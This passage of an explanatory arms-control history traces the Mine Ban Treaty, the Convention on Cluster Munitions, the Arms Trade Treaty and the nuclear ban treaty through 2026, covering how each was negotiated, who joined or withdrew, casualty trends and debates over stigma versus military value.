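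The United States, and at first Britain and France, preferred to negotiate instead in the Conference on Disarmament, the consensus forum where India had just blocked the test ban. That would have had the advantage of including Russia and China, but the members could not even agree to start. Then Labour won the British election in May 1997, the Socialists won the French one a month later, and both new governments backed the Ottawa process. A change of government had also brought Australia round to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The landmine campaign also received unusual public attention. Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through an Angolan minefield in January 1997, and she died the day before the Oslo talks opened.

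### What Washington asked for

President Clinton had called for the eventual elimination of anti-personnel mines in 1994, and in August 1997 he decided to send a delegation to Oslo. The delegation insisted on several changes to the draft as a condition for signing.

| What the United States wanted | Why the others refused |
|---|---|
| An exception for South Korea, where mines would slow a North Korean invasion | Any government with a dangerous border could claim the same |
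| A definition that left out anti-personnel mines packed together with anti-tank mines to protect them | Other armies could keep banned mines by giving them a new label |
| Entry into force only after all five great powers had ratified, or else a nine-year delay for some duties | One great power could keep the treaty from ever starting, and armies could go on laying mines during a delay |
| A right to withdraw quickly in wartime | The ban would lapse just when armies most wanted mines |

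The American case was stronger than campaigners usually admitted. The anti-personnel mines in the mixed systems destroyed themselves within hours or days, so they had caused few of the injuries the campaign was about. But the core group thought one exception would lead to others, and the condition about the five great powers would have repeated the mistake of the 44-state clause in the test ban treaty. Washington could have insisted on its terms under a consensus rule, but in Oslo it needed allies and found only a handful. The delegates gave it an extra day to make a last offer, and on 17 September Clinton announced that the United States would not sign. The conference adopted the text the next day.

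On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa, two months after the campaign and Williams won the Nobel Peace Prize. It entered into force on 1 March 1999, after forty ratifications. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, and they cannot attach reservations. Verification is weak. Members report on their own compliance every year and can vote to send a fact-finding mission, but the campaign's researchers do much of the checking and publish their findings in an annual report, Landmine Monitor.

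### Members, stockpiles and casualties

The treaty easily passes the test of adoption, with 162 parties, more than four-fifths of the world's states. Membership peaked at 166 in 2025, and since then five states have left and Lebanon has joined.

Most members have also obeyed the ban, and many had mines to give up, whereas almost none of the members of the hollow treaty in the drone example had ever owned the weapon. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports that 94 members have destroyed a total of more than 55 million mines. The failures are few but not trivial. Greece should have finished destroying its stock in 2008 and Ukraine in 2010, but both still have mines. In July 2025, Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines along their disputed border, which Cambodia denies. Clearance is also far behind schedule. Of the 32 members with current deadlines for clearing their land,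 26 had been working on it for twenty years or more.

Casualties fell sharply in the treaty's first fifteen years but are now well above their lowest point. The campaign's researchers recorded about 9,000 people killed or injured in 1999 and fewer than 3,500 in 2013. In 2025 the figure was 6,929, the highest since 2020, and about 84 per cent of the victims were civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), a report on the newest Landmine Monitor. Just over half of the 2025 casualties were in Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), neither of which has joined the treaty.

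Besides the weapon the treaty was written to abolish, these totals include unexploded shells and bombs, and improvised mines, which armed groups make themselves. In 2024, improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties and factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540. The figure for factory-made mines is more worrying for the treaty, because it had tripled since 2020 and was the highest since 2011.

Contamination is also hard to compare over time. Global Rift reports that the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 by 2024. The demining charity MAG, in *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), puts it at at least 65 states and other areas, but this includes places where mines are only suspected.

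The treaty probably reduced the harm from landmines. The mines its members destroyed can't injure anyone, and cleared land stays safe unless somebody mines it again. But the treaty's effect is largest where governments joined, and recent wars in countries that did not join have undone much of the gain.

### How far the outsiders changed

Amnesty International USA counted 41 states that had stopped making anti-personnel mines, out of more than fifty that once made them. Landmine Monitor's 2025 list had twelve producers, none of them party to the ban treaty, including Russia, China, India and Pakistan. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively making or developing mines. The other eight were listed because they had not promised to stop.

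Use by governments had also become rare. Amnesty wrote in 2020 that only the government forces of Syria, Myanmar and North Korea had laid mines in the previous five years. That changed with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Landmine Monitor's editors said at UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025) that researchers had since identified at least thirteen types of anti-personnel mine used by Russian and Ukrainian forces, and that photographs Russian forces posted online show some types delivered by drone. Myanmar's army has also laid more mines, and Iran and North Korea have mined their borders.

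The United States came closer to following the treaty than any other country outside it. According to the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, it last used anti-personnel mines in Iraq and Kuwait in 1991, except for one mine in Afghanistan in 2002. It stopped exporting them in 1992 and making them in 1997. The treaty cannot explain why the United States stopped using and exporting mines, because it had stopped both before the treaty existed. The campaign against mines may be part of the reason. The treaty may also help explain why American forces did not resume using mines in Kosovo or during the long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

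Better evidence comes from 2014, when the Obama administration announced that it would neither make nor buy any more anti-personnel mines and that it was "diligently" looking for a way to join the treaty. Just Security, an American law and policy site, pointed out that the announcement came on the last day of a review conference of the treaty's members in Mozambique. The timing suggests that the administration cared what the members thought. Later that year it also ruled out using the mines anywhere except Korea.

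Since then the policy has changed with each president. In January 2020 the White House cancelled Obama's limits, saying they could put American troops "at a severe disadvantage". President Biden restored them in 2022, but in late 2024 he approved two shipments of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (Mutalov, 2024) reports that the US defense secretary said Ukraine needed the mines to slow the Russian advance. Ukraine was a party to the ban treaty, so it had no right to accept them.

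In a December 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dropped all geographic limits on the use of mines and let regional commanders decide when to use them (Department of War, 2025). But he kept an older American commitment to use only mines that destroy themselves within thirty days. American policy is now close to the UN rules of 1996, and stricter in some respects, but it no longer follows the Mine Ban Treaty.

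Judged by how countries outside it have behaved, the treaty did better from 1999 to 2021 than a realist would expect, and it has done much worse since. It never restrained Myanmar, and it did not restrain Russia once Russia was fighting a major war.

### Was it stigma, or a weapon that armies hardly needed?

In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), the political scientist Richard Price explains how campaigners made landmines shameful. They collected evidence about victims, which turned a technical military matter into a public issue, and built networks that included sympathetic government officials. They also tied mines to rules that people already accepted, which Price calls grafting. Soldiers are not supposed to attack civilians, and most people already considered chemical weapons unacceptable, so campaigners described mines as indiscriminate in the same way. Finally, they made governments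 justify themselves in public. This shifted the burden of proof from critics, who had been expected to show that mines did more harm than good, to armies, many of which could not show that they needed them.

Price's account fits what American officials have done since. They first defended an exception for Korea, then self-destructing mines, and even Hegseth promises in his memo to limit "the risk of harm to non-combatants". As with the Korean case that Finnemore and Sikkink discussed, such statements are better evidence that the norm exists than that it changes what armies do.

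Adam Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) argues that a treaty can add to stigma because smaller states can use law to build expectations that reach beyond the members. A treaty states exactly what the standard is, and its regular meetings keep attention on the issue and give members repeated chances to ask outsiders what they are doing about it. Outsiders can then find it useful to act partly as if they belonged. China, for instance, has never joined, but in 2005 it began voting for the UN General Assembly's annual resolution in support of the treaty. Fourteen non-members, including India, Israel, South Korea and Myanmar, sent observers to the members' meeting in December 2025, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025). Myanmar's army was laying mines at the time, so attendance is a poor guide to conduct.

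A simpler explanation is that anti-personnel mines had little military value. In 1996 a retired British brigadier studied 26 conflicts since 1940 for the Red Cross and found little evidence that the mines had affected the outcome of any of them. That year fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, told Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible. Raymond Johansen, who heads the demining organisation Norwegian People's Aid, says in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) that the mines have very limited use in modern war. If that is right, the treaty is weak evidence that small and middle powers can shape norms, because states gave up a weapon they did not need, as realists would expect.

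The Department of War disagrees, arguing in its memo that mines slow an attacker, push enemy troops into places where other weapons can hit them, and let a defender hold ground with fewer soldiers. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since Norwegian People's Aid campaigns for the ban and commanders rarely want fewer weapons. But their positions are less opposed than they seem, because mines help an outnumbered army defend a long front but are much less useful to an army that expects to attack and keep moving, as most Western armies did between 1991 and 2022.

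Low military value therefore explains a good deal of the treaty's early success, but not all of it. The Pentagon valued mines enough to keep the United States out of a popular treaty, yet American forces went decades almost without using them. Finland also thought mines useful and stayed out for years because of its long border with Russia, but it joined in 2012 and then destroyed about a million of them. It more likely did so because of the pressure of being one of the last EU members outside the treaty than because it suddenly stopped seeing mines as useful.

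### Five withdrawals and a suspension

No state had left the treaty before 2025. In March of that year, ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving, and Finland's prime minister followed in April, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). All five governments cited the threat from Russia as their reason.

Article 20 of the treaty allows a state to withdraw six months after it notifies the other members, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council and explains its reasons in full. The three Baltic states gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, so the last of the five withdrawals took effect on 20 February 2026. All five states promised to keep observing the laws of war and supporting mine clearance. The remaining members recorded their "regret" at a meeting in December 2025. New Zealand, speaking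 also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too mild.

Three of the countries that withdrew plan to make or buy mines. Teknisk Ukeblad reports that, according to Norwegian People's Aid, Poland plans to buy nearly 15 million from Polish manufacturers and Finland plans to make a million from 2028. Lithuania also intends to produce them. Poland's order alone would equal more than a quarter of all the mines that members have destroyed since the treaty began.

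Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under Article 20, if a state is in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over. Ukraine's president announced a withdrawal in June 2025 anyway. In July the government instead told the UN that it had decided "to suspend the operation" of the treaty, relying on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

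The International Campaign to Ban Landmines replied that the Vienna Convention did not authorise a suspension in these circumstances, and that a suspension could amount to a reservation, which the Mine Ban Treaty forbids. Austria, Belgium, Switzerland, Norway and Colombia formally objected, although most of them support Ukraine in the war. In December the members agreed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation", so Ukraine is still bound. The decision has changed little in practice. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty intersessional meeting* (2026) cited signs that people and companies in Ukraine were making anti-personnel mines and that Ukrainian forces were using them.

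The drafters wrote the wartime clause so that no state could drop the ban in the middle of a war, an option Washington had wanted. On paper, the clause keeps Ukraine bound by the ban while it is at war. But it also gives a government that fears attack a reason to leave early, because leaving once an attack begins would be too late. Poland, Finland and the Baltic states left while they were still at peace.

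Their departure is strong evidence for the realists. These states kept the rule while they gave up little by doing so, and abandoned it when they began to fear an invasion by a neighbour that had never accepted it. Keeping the rule would be safer for a frontline member only if its neighbour kept it too, and a ban among willing states cannot secure that.

However, the norm did not collapse. The five governments withdrew through the legal procedure, and by December 2026 no other member had left. Lebanon joined in 2026, during an armed conflict on its territory. Norway also has a land border with Russia but has stayed in, so fear of Russia was not enough on its own to make a government leave. Norway had helped lead the process and hosted the Oslo talks, so leaving would probably have done it more political damage than it did Poland or Finland.

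## 2006 to 2026: Cluster munitions, the arms trade and two ways round a veto

Canada and its partners got their landmine ban by leaving a forum that worked by consensus. In November 2006 Norway took cluster munitions out of the UN weapons talks, which also worked by consensus, and set up a stand-alone process like the one that began in Ottawa. Less than three weeks later the UN General Assembly voted 153 to 1 to begin work on an arms trade treaty. Supporters of that treaty stayed inside the UN, and when three governments used the consensus rule to block the text more than six years later, the Assembly outvoted them.

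### Norway's process, from Oslo to Dublin

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets, over a wide area. Riordan explains the weapon's military appeal in *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a legal history for the United Nations. A single bomb leaves one crater in a runway, which the other side can quickly fill, while a cluster attack can leave hundreds. But armies have used cluster munitions against almost every kind of target, and many bomblets fail to explode and lie in fields and streets like mines.

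The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons discussed cluster munitions for five years without agreeing even to negotiate a ban. In the summer of 2006, Israel's war with Hezbollah left up to 4 million bomblets in Lebanon, and many governments changed their minds. The convention's members met that November and again could not agree on a mandate to negotiate. On the last day, Norway announced that it would hold its own conference.

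Forty-six states endorsed the goal of a ban in Oslo in February 2007. A core group of Norway, Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru and the Holy See wrote the drafts, and 138 states met in Vienna that December to discuss one of them. In Wellington, in February 2008, the core group left its text unchanged and put everyone else's amendments in a separate compendium. Governments that wanted a weaker treaty therefore had to win each change at the final conference in Dublin. Like the landmine talks, that conference admitted only states that had endorsed a declaration beforehand.

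Britain went to the Dublin conference hoping to keep some of its cluster munitions, but on 28 May 2008 Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that it would give up all of them. The 107 participating states adopted the treaty by acclamation on 30 May, fifteen months after the Oslo meeting, and it entered into force in August 2010.

The United States, Russia and China stayed with the older forum, where they backed a weaker agreement that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. Norway, Austria, Mexico and dozens of other states opposed it in 2011 because it would have made newer munitions look legitimate. The forum needed consensus, so this time the supporters of a ban were able to block the agreement.

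### A definition based on counting and weighing

Governments that wanted to keep cluster munitions proposed limiting the failure rate, for example by requiring that fewer than 1 per cent of bomblets fail to explode. Testers measure such rates on hard, flat ground. In a war, crews fire in a hurry, and bomblets land in mud or catch in trees. Norwegian People's Aid and two weapons specialists studied the M85, an Israeli bomblet with a self-destruct device. Its supporters claimed a failure rate of about 1 per cent, but the researchers found that roughly 10 per cent had failed in southern Lebanon.

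Article 2 of the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) defines a cluster munition by its design. The term covers any conventional munition designed to scatter explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. Apart from special cases such as flares and air-defence weapons, such a munition escapes the ban only if it meets all five of the article's conditions.

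| Condition | M864 artillery shell (US) | CBU-105 bomb (US) | SMArt 155 artillery shell (Germany) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | No, 72 | No, 40 | Yes, 2 |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | No | No | Yes |
| Each detects and attacks a single target | No | Yes | Yes |
| Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism | No | Yes | Yes |
| Each also deactivates itself electronically | No | Yes | Yes |
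| Result | Banned | Banned | Allowed |

The first three conditions keep the weapon from covering a wide area. The other two deal with duds. If a submunition neither hits a target nor destroys itself, it must become unable to explode when an essential part, such as a battery, runs down. The CBU-105 was the most advanced American cluster bomb, with sensors that detect vehicles, and its makers could have argued for it under a reliability rule. The Dublin text bans it because it carries too many submunitions.

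The thresholds were partly a compromise, since they exempted anti-tank shells that Germany, France and Sweden had developed. But a technician can check the number and weight of the submunitions by opening one shell, and can check most of the other criteria in the design documents, without having to predict how the weapon will behave in battle. Canada copied the definition almost word for word into a criminal statute, the *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014).

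Myanmar has not joined the treaty, but it has also used the definition to defend itself. In 2024, after a UN investigator accused its army of dropping cluster munitions on civilians, its diplomats replied that the weapons did not have the characteristics set out in the treaty. Researchers dispute this.

The treaty defines cluster munitions clearly, but it has no inspectors to verify compliance. Members are required to report on themselves every year, and only about half do so regularly. If one member suspects another of breaking the treaty, it can send questions through the UN Secretary-General, wait 28 days for an answer and then raise the matter at a members' meeting.

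### Article 21 and allies who use the weapon

Most NATO members wanted to join the ban, but their armies planned to fight beside American forces, which were going to keep their cluster munitions. Article 1 of the treaty forbids members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what it bans. A strict reading might have made a Dutch or Canadian officer a criminal for planning an operation in which American aircraft dropped cluster bombs.

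Article 21 therefore lets members take part in military operations with non-members that might use cluster munitions. Members still may not use, make, store or transfer the weapons, or expressly ask for them when they alone control the choice of munitions. They must also tell their allies about the ban and do their best to discourage them from using cluster munitions. Riordan defends the compromise by arguing that troops who need an ally's firepower to survive can rarely dictate which shells the ally fires.

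Campaigners saw a loophole in Article 21 and read it narrowly. On their reading, it protects a soldier for merely serving in a coalition, but the ban on assistance still applies to anything that soldier knowingly does to help with a cluster attack. Canada read the article more broadly, and its 2014 law lets Canadians seconded to an ally's forces direct operations that may involve the weapon. Earl Turcotte, who had led Canada's delegation in the negotiations, left the government in protest at the draft law.

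The arguments became more practical once the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine. According to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025), the yearly survey by the campaign for the ban, it announced at least seven transfers between July 2023 and October 2024, and some of the shells crossed Germany, which is a party to the treaty. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to move almost 50,000 more from Türkiye to Ukraine with the help of private companies, including one from Bulgaria, which is also a party. Article 21 covers "military cooperation and operations", and a commercial shipment by a Bulgarian company does not seem to fit that description. Without Article 21, though, the treaty would probably have had far fewer NATO members than the 23 that belonged to it in 2025.

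### Investors and the last American producer

The convention does not mention investment, but several governments read its ban on assistance as covering investment in producers. Belgium had already outlawed such investment in 2007, and other countries followed. Pension funds also sold their shares in producers. In early 2009, Norway's government fund, one of the largest investors in the world, excluded the American company Textron, which made the CBU-105.

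Textron announced in August 2016 that it would stop making the bomb, which left the United States without an active producer. Campaigners count this as a success for the stigma, and the exclusions had made Textron's shares harder for some funds to hold. But Textron blamed the difficulty of getting political approval for foreign sales. Three months earlier, the Obama administration had held up deliveries to Saudi Arabia, whose air force had used the bombs in Yemen. The American military was also no longer buying them. The stigma probably worked mainly by making Washington reluctant to be associated with those attacks, with investors adding to the pressure.

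American policy had already moved in the same direction. Congress first restricted exports in December 2007, during the Oslo process, though that law ran for only one year, according to Common Dreams' *Middle East and North Africa US Cuts Cluster Bomb Supply* (2009). Later laws limited exports to weapons that left no more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. In June 2008, three weeks after the Dublin conference, Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the armed forces to stop using less reliable types by the end of 2018. The timing suggests that the treaty influenced American policy. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, researchers confirmed only one more American use, in Yemen in 2009.

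These limits did not last. The Pentagon dropped the 2018 deadline in 2017. To supply Ukraine in 2023, President Biden had to set aside the 1 per cent rule on exports. In September 2025, Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the US Department of Defense, five years after announcing that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them. Mines Action Canada (2026) adds that the United States intends to resume production itself. Pressure on one company had closed a production line, but it could not stop a government that wanted the weapon again from ordering it elsewhere.

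### Obedient members and a rising toll

The convention has 112 parties, fifty fewer than the Mine Ban Treaty, and its membership has nearly stopped growing. Since September 2021, only Nigeria has ratified it and only South Sudan and Vanuatu have acceded.

The convention's members have an almost perfect record. No party is confirmed to have used cluster munitions since 2008, and none has made them since joining. According to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the latest Cluster Munition Monitor, 42 members have destroyed their declared stocks, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions. Riordan points out that most early members had no stocks to begin with, but Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands gave up weapons their armies had bought for a war in Europe.

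States outside the convention have been much less restrained. Syria's government used cluster munitions heavily from 2012 to 2020, with Russian support, despite condemnation from about 130 countries. Russia has used them in Ukraine since the first day of its full-scale invasion, and Ukraine has used them since March 2022. The 2026 edition adds Iran, which fired them repeatedly at Israel that year, and Thailand, which used them against Cambodia in 2025. Thailand had voted for the General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the convention seven months before, so a vote for that resolution is weak evidence of restraint.

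Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, and civilians made up 87 per cent of those whose status was known. That was the third-highest total since the count began in 2010, behind a peak of 1,172 in 2022, according to B.T.'s *Flere end 1000 er blevet dræbt eller såret af klyngebomber i 2025* (2026), a Danish news report. The figure for 2024 was 314, but part of the increase may come from better counting, since nobody recorded the casualties of about 40 attacks in Ukraine in 2024. Ukraine accounted for 927 of the 2025 casualties. Almost nine-tenths of the world total came from new attacks in Ukraine and Myanmar, neither of which has joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and the rest came from bomblets left by earlier attacks.

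Some signs of a stigma against cluster munitions remain. Thailand's army insisted that it had aimed only at military targets, and Cambodia and Israel both denounced the use of cluster munitions against them, although neither has joined the ban. The UN General Assembly's resolution on the ban still got 138 votes in December 2025, including 25 from states that haven't joined it. But the United States, which had always abstained before, voted against the resolution. Russia cast the only other vote against it.

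Lithuania's change of position was more damaging. It had led the sponsors of the first such resolution in 2015. It gave notice of withdrawal in September 2024, four days before a members' meeting, and left on 6 March 2025. Lithuania had never owned cluster munitions, but its government said that Russia was using them widely, that no other state in its region had followed it into the treaty and that it now needed "a full spectrum of defensive tools". No state had left a humanitarian treaty banning a whole class of weapon before. Tamar Gabelnick, director of the Cluster Munition Coalition (2025), said the decision had already affected the Mine Ban Treaty. The five states that left that treaty announced their plans within a month of Lithuania's exit, but they might well have done so anyway. By the review conference in Laos in September 2026, no other party had followed Lithuania out of the cluster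 munitions ban.

### The Arms Trade Treaty, from consensus to a vote

The arms trade campaign wanted to regulate sales, not ban a weapon. In the 1990s Óscar Arias, a former president of Costa Rica, and other Nobel Peace Prize winners proposed a code of conduct for exporters. Argentina, Australia, Britain, Costa Rica, Finland, Japan and Kenya sponsored the Assembly's 2006 resolution. They needed the large exporters to join, because a treaty among states that sell few arms would leave most of the trade unregulated.

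The United States cast the only vote against that resolution. The Obama administration reversed the American position in 2009 on condition that the negotiations ran by consensus, and the sponsors agreed. The first conference ended without a treaty in July 2012, when the United States, Russia and others asked for more time.

The second conference met in New York in March 2013 under an Australian diplomat, Peter Woolcott. On 28 March, the last day, Iran, North Korea and Syria refused to accept his final text. Iran complained that the text left exporters free to arm aggressors while letting them deny weapons to states defending themselves. All three also had a more immediate reason to object, since each was under some form of arms embargo.

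The sponsors had prepared for this. The resolution that set up the conference required its president to report to the Assembly as soon as it ended. Kenya, speaking for a group that included Britain and the United States, asked for the text to be sent to the Assembly, much as Australia had taken the test ban treaty there in 1996. On 2 April the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The same three states voted against it, and Russia, China and India were among the abstainers.

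Getting round the veto took five days, but negotiators had already weakened the text in seeking consensus. Article 6 bans a transfer if the exporter knows that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. In other cases, Article 7 requires the exporter to weigh the risk of serious violations and to refuse only if that risk is "overriding", a word the treaty does not define. Many states had wanted a lower threshold. The treaty's controls on ammunition are also weaker than those on the guns that fire it, largely because the United States objected to tracking ammunition.

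### Who joined, and whether their exports changed

The treaty entered into force in December 2014 and now has more than 110 parties, though Russia has never signed it. Secretary of State John Kerry signed it for the United States in September 2013, but the Senate never voted on it. President Trump announced at a National Rifle Association meeting in April 2019 that he would withdraw the signature, and in July his government told the UN that it did not intend to join and had no obligations from having signed. China had objected in 2013 to adopting an arms treaty by vote, but in September 2019 it said that it had begun the process of joining, and it became a party in 2020. Joining after the United States had backed out let China appear the more responsible power, and it required little of China because the treaty leaves each exporter to assess its own sales.

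Even so, the membership is unusual for a treaty that smaller states started. According to the Swedish peace institute SIPRI, the United States and Russia supplied about half of the world's exports of major arms between 2020 and 2024. France, China, Germany, Italy and Britain, all parties to the treaty, supplied roughly another 30 per cent.

There is little evidence that joining the Arms Trade Treaty changed what its members sell. The clearest cases come from courts. In June 2019 the English Court of Appeal ruled that ministers had acted unlawfully in licensing arms for Saudi Arabia's war in Yemen without assessing whether earlier Saudi air strikes had broken the laws of war. Britain granted no new licences for arms for that war for about a year. Ministers then made the assessment, described possible violations as "isolated incidents" and resumed licensing. The court had relied on licensing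 rules derived from a European code older than the treaty, so it might have ruled the same way without the treaty.

In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court, citing the treaty among other rules, ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 fighter parts to Israel. The Dutch Supreme Court decided in October 2025 that weighing the risk was the government's job and told it to reconsider the licence. Britain suspended about 30 of some 350 licences for Israel in September 2024 but exempted F-35 parts that went through the international supply pool. Such rules can delay a sale and force ministers to explain it, but they rarely stop one that a government considers strategically important.

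China has no comparable court cases, and its conduct is less encouraging. Tom Andrews, the UN's investigator on Myanmar, reported in 2023 that Myanmar's army had imported about $267 million of arms and related goods from China since its coup in February 2021. China had joined the treaty several months before the coup, and the army's attacks on civilians were widely known. Members' annual reports would help outsiders to judge such sales, but many states file late, keep their reports confidential or do not file.

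### The price of each route

By leaving the forum, the cluster munitions group gained control of the text. It could refuse the reliability test, insist on the count of submunitions and confine its main concession to Article 21. But the largest users and producers took no part and did not see the treaty as theirs. Some capable armies gave up the weapon because of the treaty, and the United States was more cautious for some years, but the treaty did not stop the users responsible for most of today's casualties.

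The arms trade group kept the exporters in the negotiations, which is a large part of why several of them joined the treaty. To keep them there, it accepted a test that each government applies to itself. Neither route secured a lasting commitment from the United States, which signed the looser arms trade treaty and then repudiated it.

Moving a text to the Assembly also works only under certain conditions. In 2013 the opponents were three isolated governments, and Russia and China abstained. The vote overcame Iran's veto over the wording, but it gave the Assembly no power over Russia's exports. If the United States had led the opposition, the sponsors could still have adopted the treaty, but the largest arms exporter would have opposed it from the start.

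## 2010 to 2026: The nuclear ban treaty that no nuclear-armed state has joined

The landmine and cluster munitions campaigns had shown smaller states how to write a ban that a weapon's largest owners opposed. Both focused on the harm the weapons did to people and negotiated where no opponent had a veto. From 2010, many of the same governments, including Norway, Austria, Mexico and Ireland, took the same approach to nuclear weapons. The resulting treaty has been in force since January 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it, so it fits the description of a hollow treaty more closely than any other treaty in this history.

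### Three conferences and a pledge

In 2010 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including all five great powers, agreed on a sentence expressing "deep concern" about the humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons. Diplomats had discussed the weapons for decades in terms of deterrence, the idea that a state will not attack if it expects a devastating reply. The sentence gave Norway a reason to ask what would happen to people after a detonation and who would help them.

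In March 2013 Norway brought 127 states to Oslo to hear from relief agencies, doctors and scientists. The five great powers agreed among themselves to stay away. The chair concluded that no state or international body was likely to cope with the emergency caused by even one nuclear detonation. Mexico hosted a second conference in Nayarit in February 2014, with 146 states. Its chair observed that states had in the past outlawed weapons before eliminating them, and called for negotiations on a binding treaty. This became the theory behind the ban, which could go ahead without the consent of nuclear-armed states.

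The third conference, in Vienna in December 2014, drew 158 states, including the United States and Britain for the first time. Austria then issued a pledge in its own name, which required no other state's agreement. Treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons outright, and Austria promised to work to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons. Another 126 states eventually endorsed what became known as the Humanitarian Pledge, so the organisers knew they had enough votes in the General Assembly.

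### The vote of July 2017

Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led the resolution to begin negotiations. In October 2016 the United States sent its NATO allies a paper urging them to vote against it rather than abstain, because a ban could have "wide-ranging" effects on the alliance. Almost all of them voted against it. The UN General Assembly passed the resolution that December by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions.

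The organisers combined the two earlier ways of avoiding a veto. They stayed inside the UN, like the supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty, but never agreed to a consensus rule. The talks took four weeks, in two sessions led by the Costa Rican diplomat Elayne Whyte Gómez. Delegates could work that fast partly because none of their states had warheads to bargain over. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the text, the Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part, largely because its parliament wanted the government to attend.

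The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition modelled on the landmine campaign, won the Nobel Peace Prize that year. The treaty needed ratification by any fifty states, so no single government could block its entry into force, as nine still do with the test ban. Honduras became the fiftieth state to ratify in October 2020, and the treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021.

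### What it forbids, and how a nuclear-armed state could join

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans its members from ever developing, testing, making, possessing, transferring, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. They may not let another state station nuclear weapons on their territory, or help anyone do what the treaty bans. They must also assist people harmed by nuclear use or testing in areas under their control, and take steps to clean up contaminated land there.

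Nearly all the ban treaty's members had already given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The ban mainly added rules on threats, stationing and assistance. The Strategist's *Nuclear norms and the UN ban treaty* argues that the ban fills a real gap on threats. The UN Charter already forbids threats of force in general, but governments make them all the time.

Article 4 gives a nuclear-armed state two ways to join the treaty. Britain, for example, could destroy its warheads first and then join, and inspectors would check that nothing was left. South Africa had likewise dismantled its six bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Or Britain could join while it still had warheads, but it would have to take them out of service immediately, submit a plan for eliminating them within sixty days, and carry out that plan by a fixed deadline. According to UNODA, the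 UN's disarmament office, the members' first meeting, in Vienna in 2022, set that deadline at ten years, with a possible extension of up to five. It also gave states that host another country's weapons, as Belgium does, ninety days to have them removed.

The treaty, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, leaves the question of how to check that a warhead has been destroyed to a "competent international authority" that its members are to designate later. Supporters say, reasonably, that nobody can design these checks properly without the states that build the warheads. But this means that a government considering whether to disarm cannot tell how it would know that its rivals had disarmed too. Critics also object that members without nuclear weapons only have to keep their existing inspection agreements, and need not accept the more intrusive ones that the International Atomic Energy Agency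 developed in the 1990s.

### Members, and their first review conference

By the end of November 2026, the treaty had 75 parties, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it (Asagiri, 2026, *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review*). The number of parties is well short of the 122 states that voted for the treaty, and less than half the membership of the Mine Ban Treaty. No NATO member has joined, and neither have Japan, South Korea or Australia, which also rely on American nuclear protection.

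The first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with South Africa presiding. It adopted a political declaration and nine decisions, all by consensus, Arete News reports in *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Melissa Parke, who heads ICAN, writes in *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026) that more countries took part than in any of the treaty's earlier meetings. In the declaration, the members reject "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and call on all countries outside the treaty to join, according to the Jiji Press report *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

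The most practical result was a voluntary mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing. It could do some good even if no nuclear-armed state ever joins the treaty. But the members put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, and the states that carried out the tests have no duty to contribute.

Six months earlier, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference had ended in deadlock. The ban's members succeeded partly because the governments whose policies they were condemning had stayed away. Those governments had shown little interest in the ban at the earlier conference. Inter Press Service reported that speakers there repeatedly praised the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a "cornerstone" but seldom acknowledged the ban, and that the final draft barely mentioned the ban.

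### More usable warheads, not fewer

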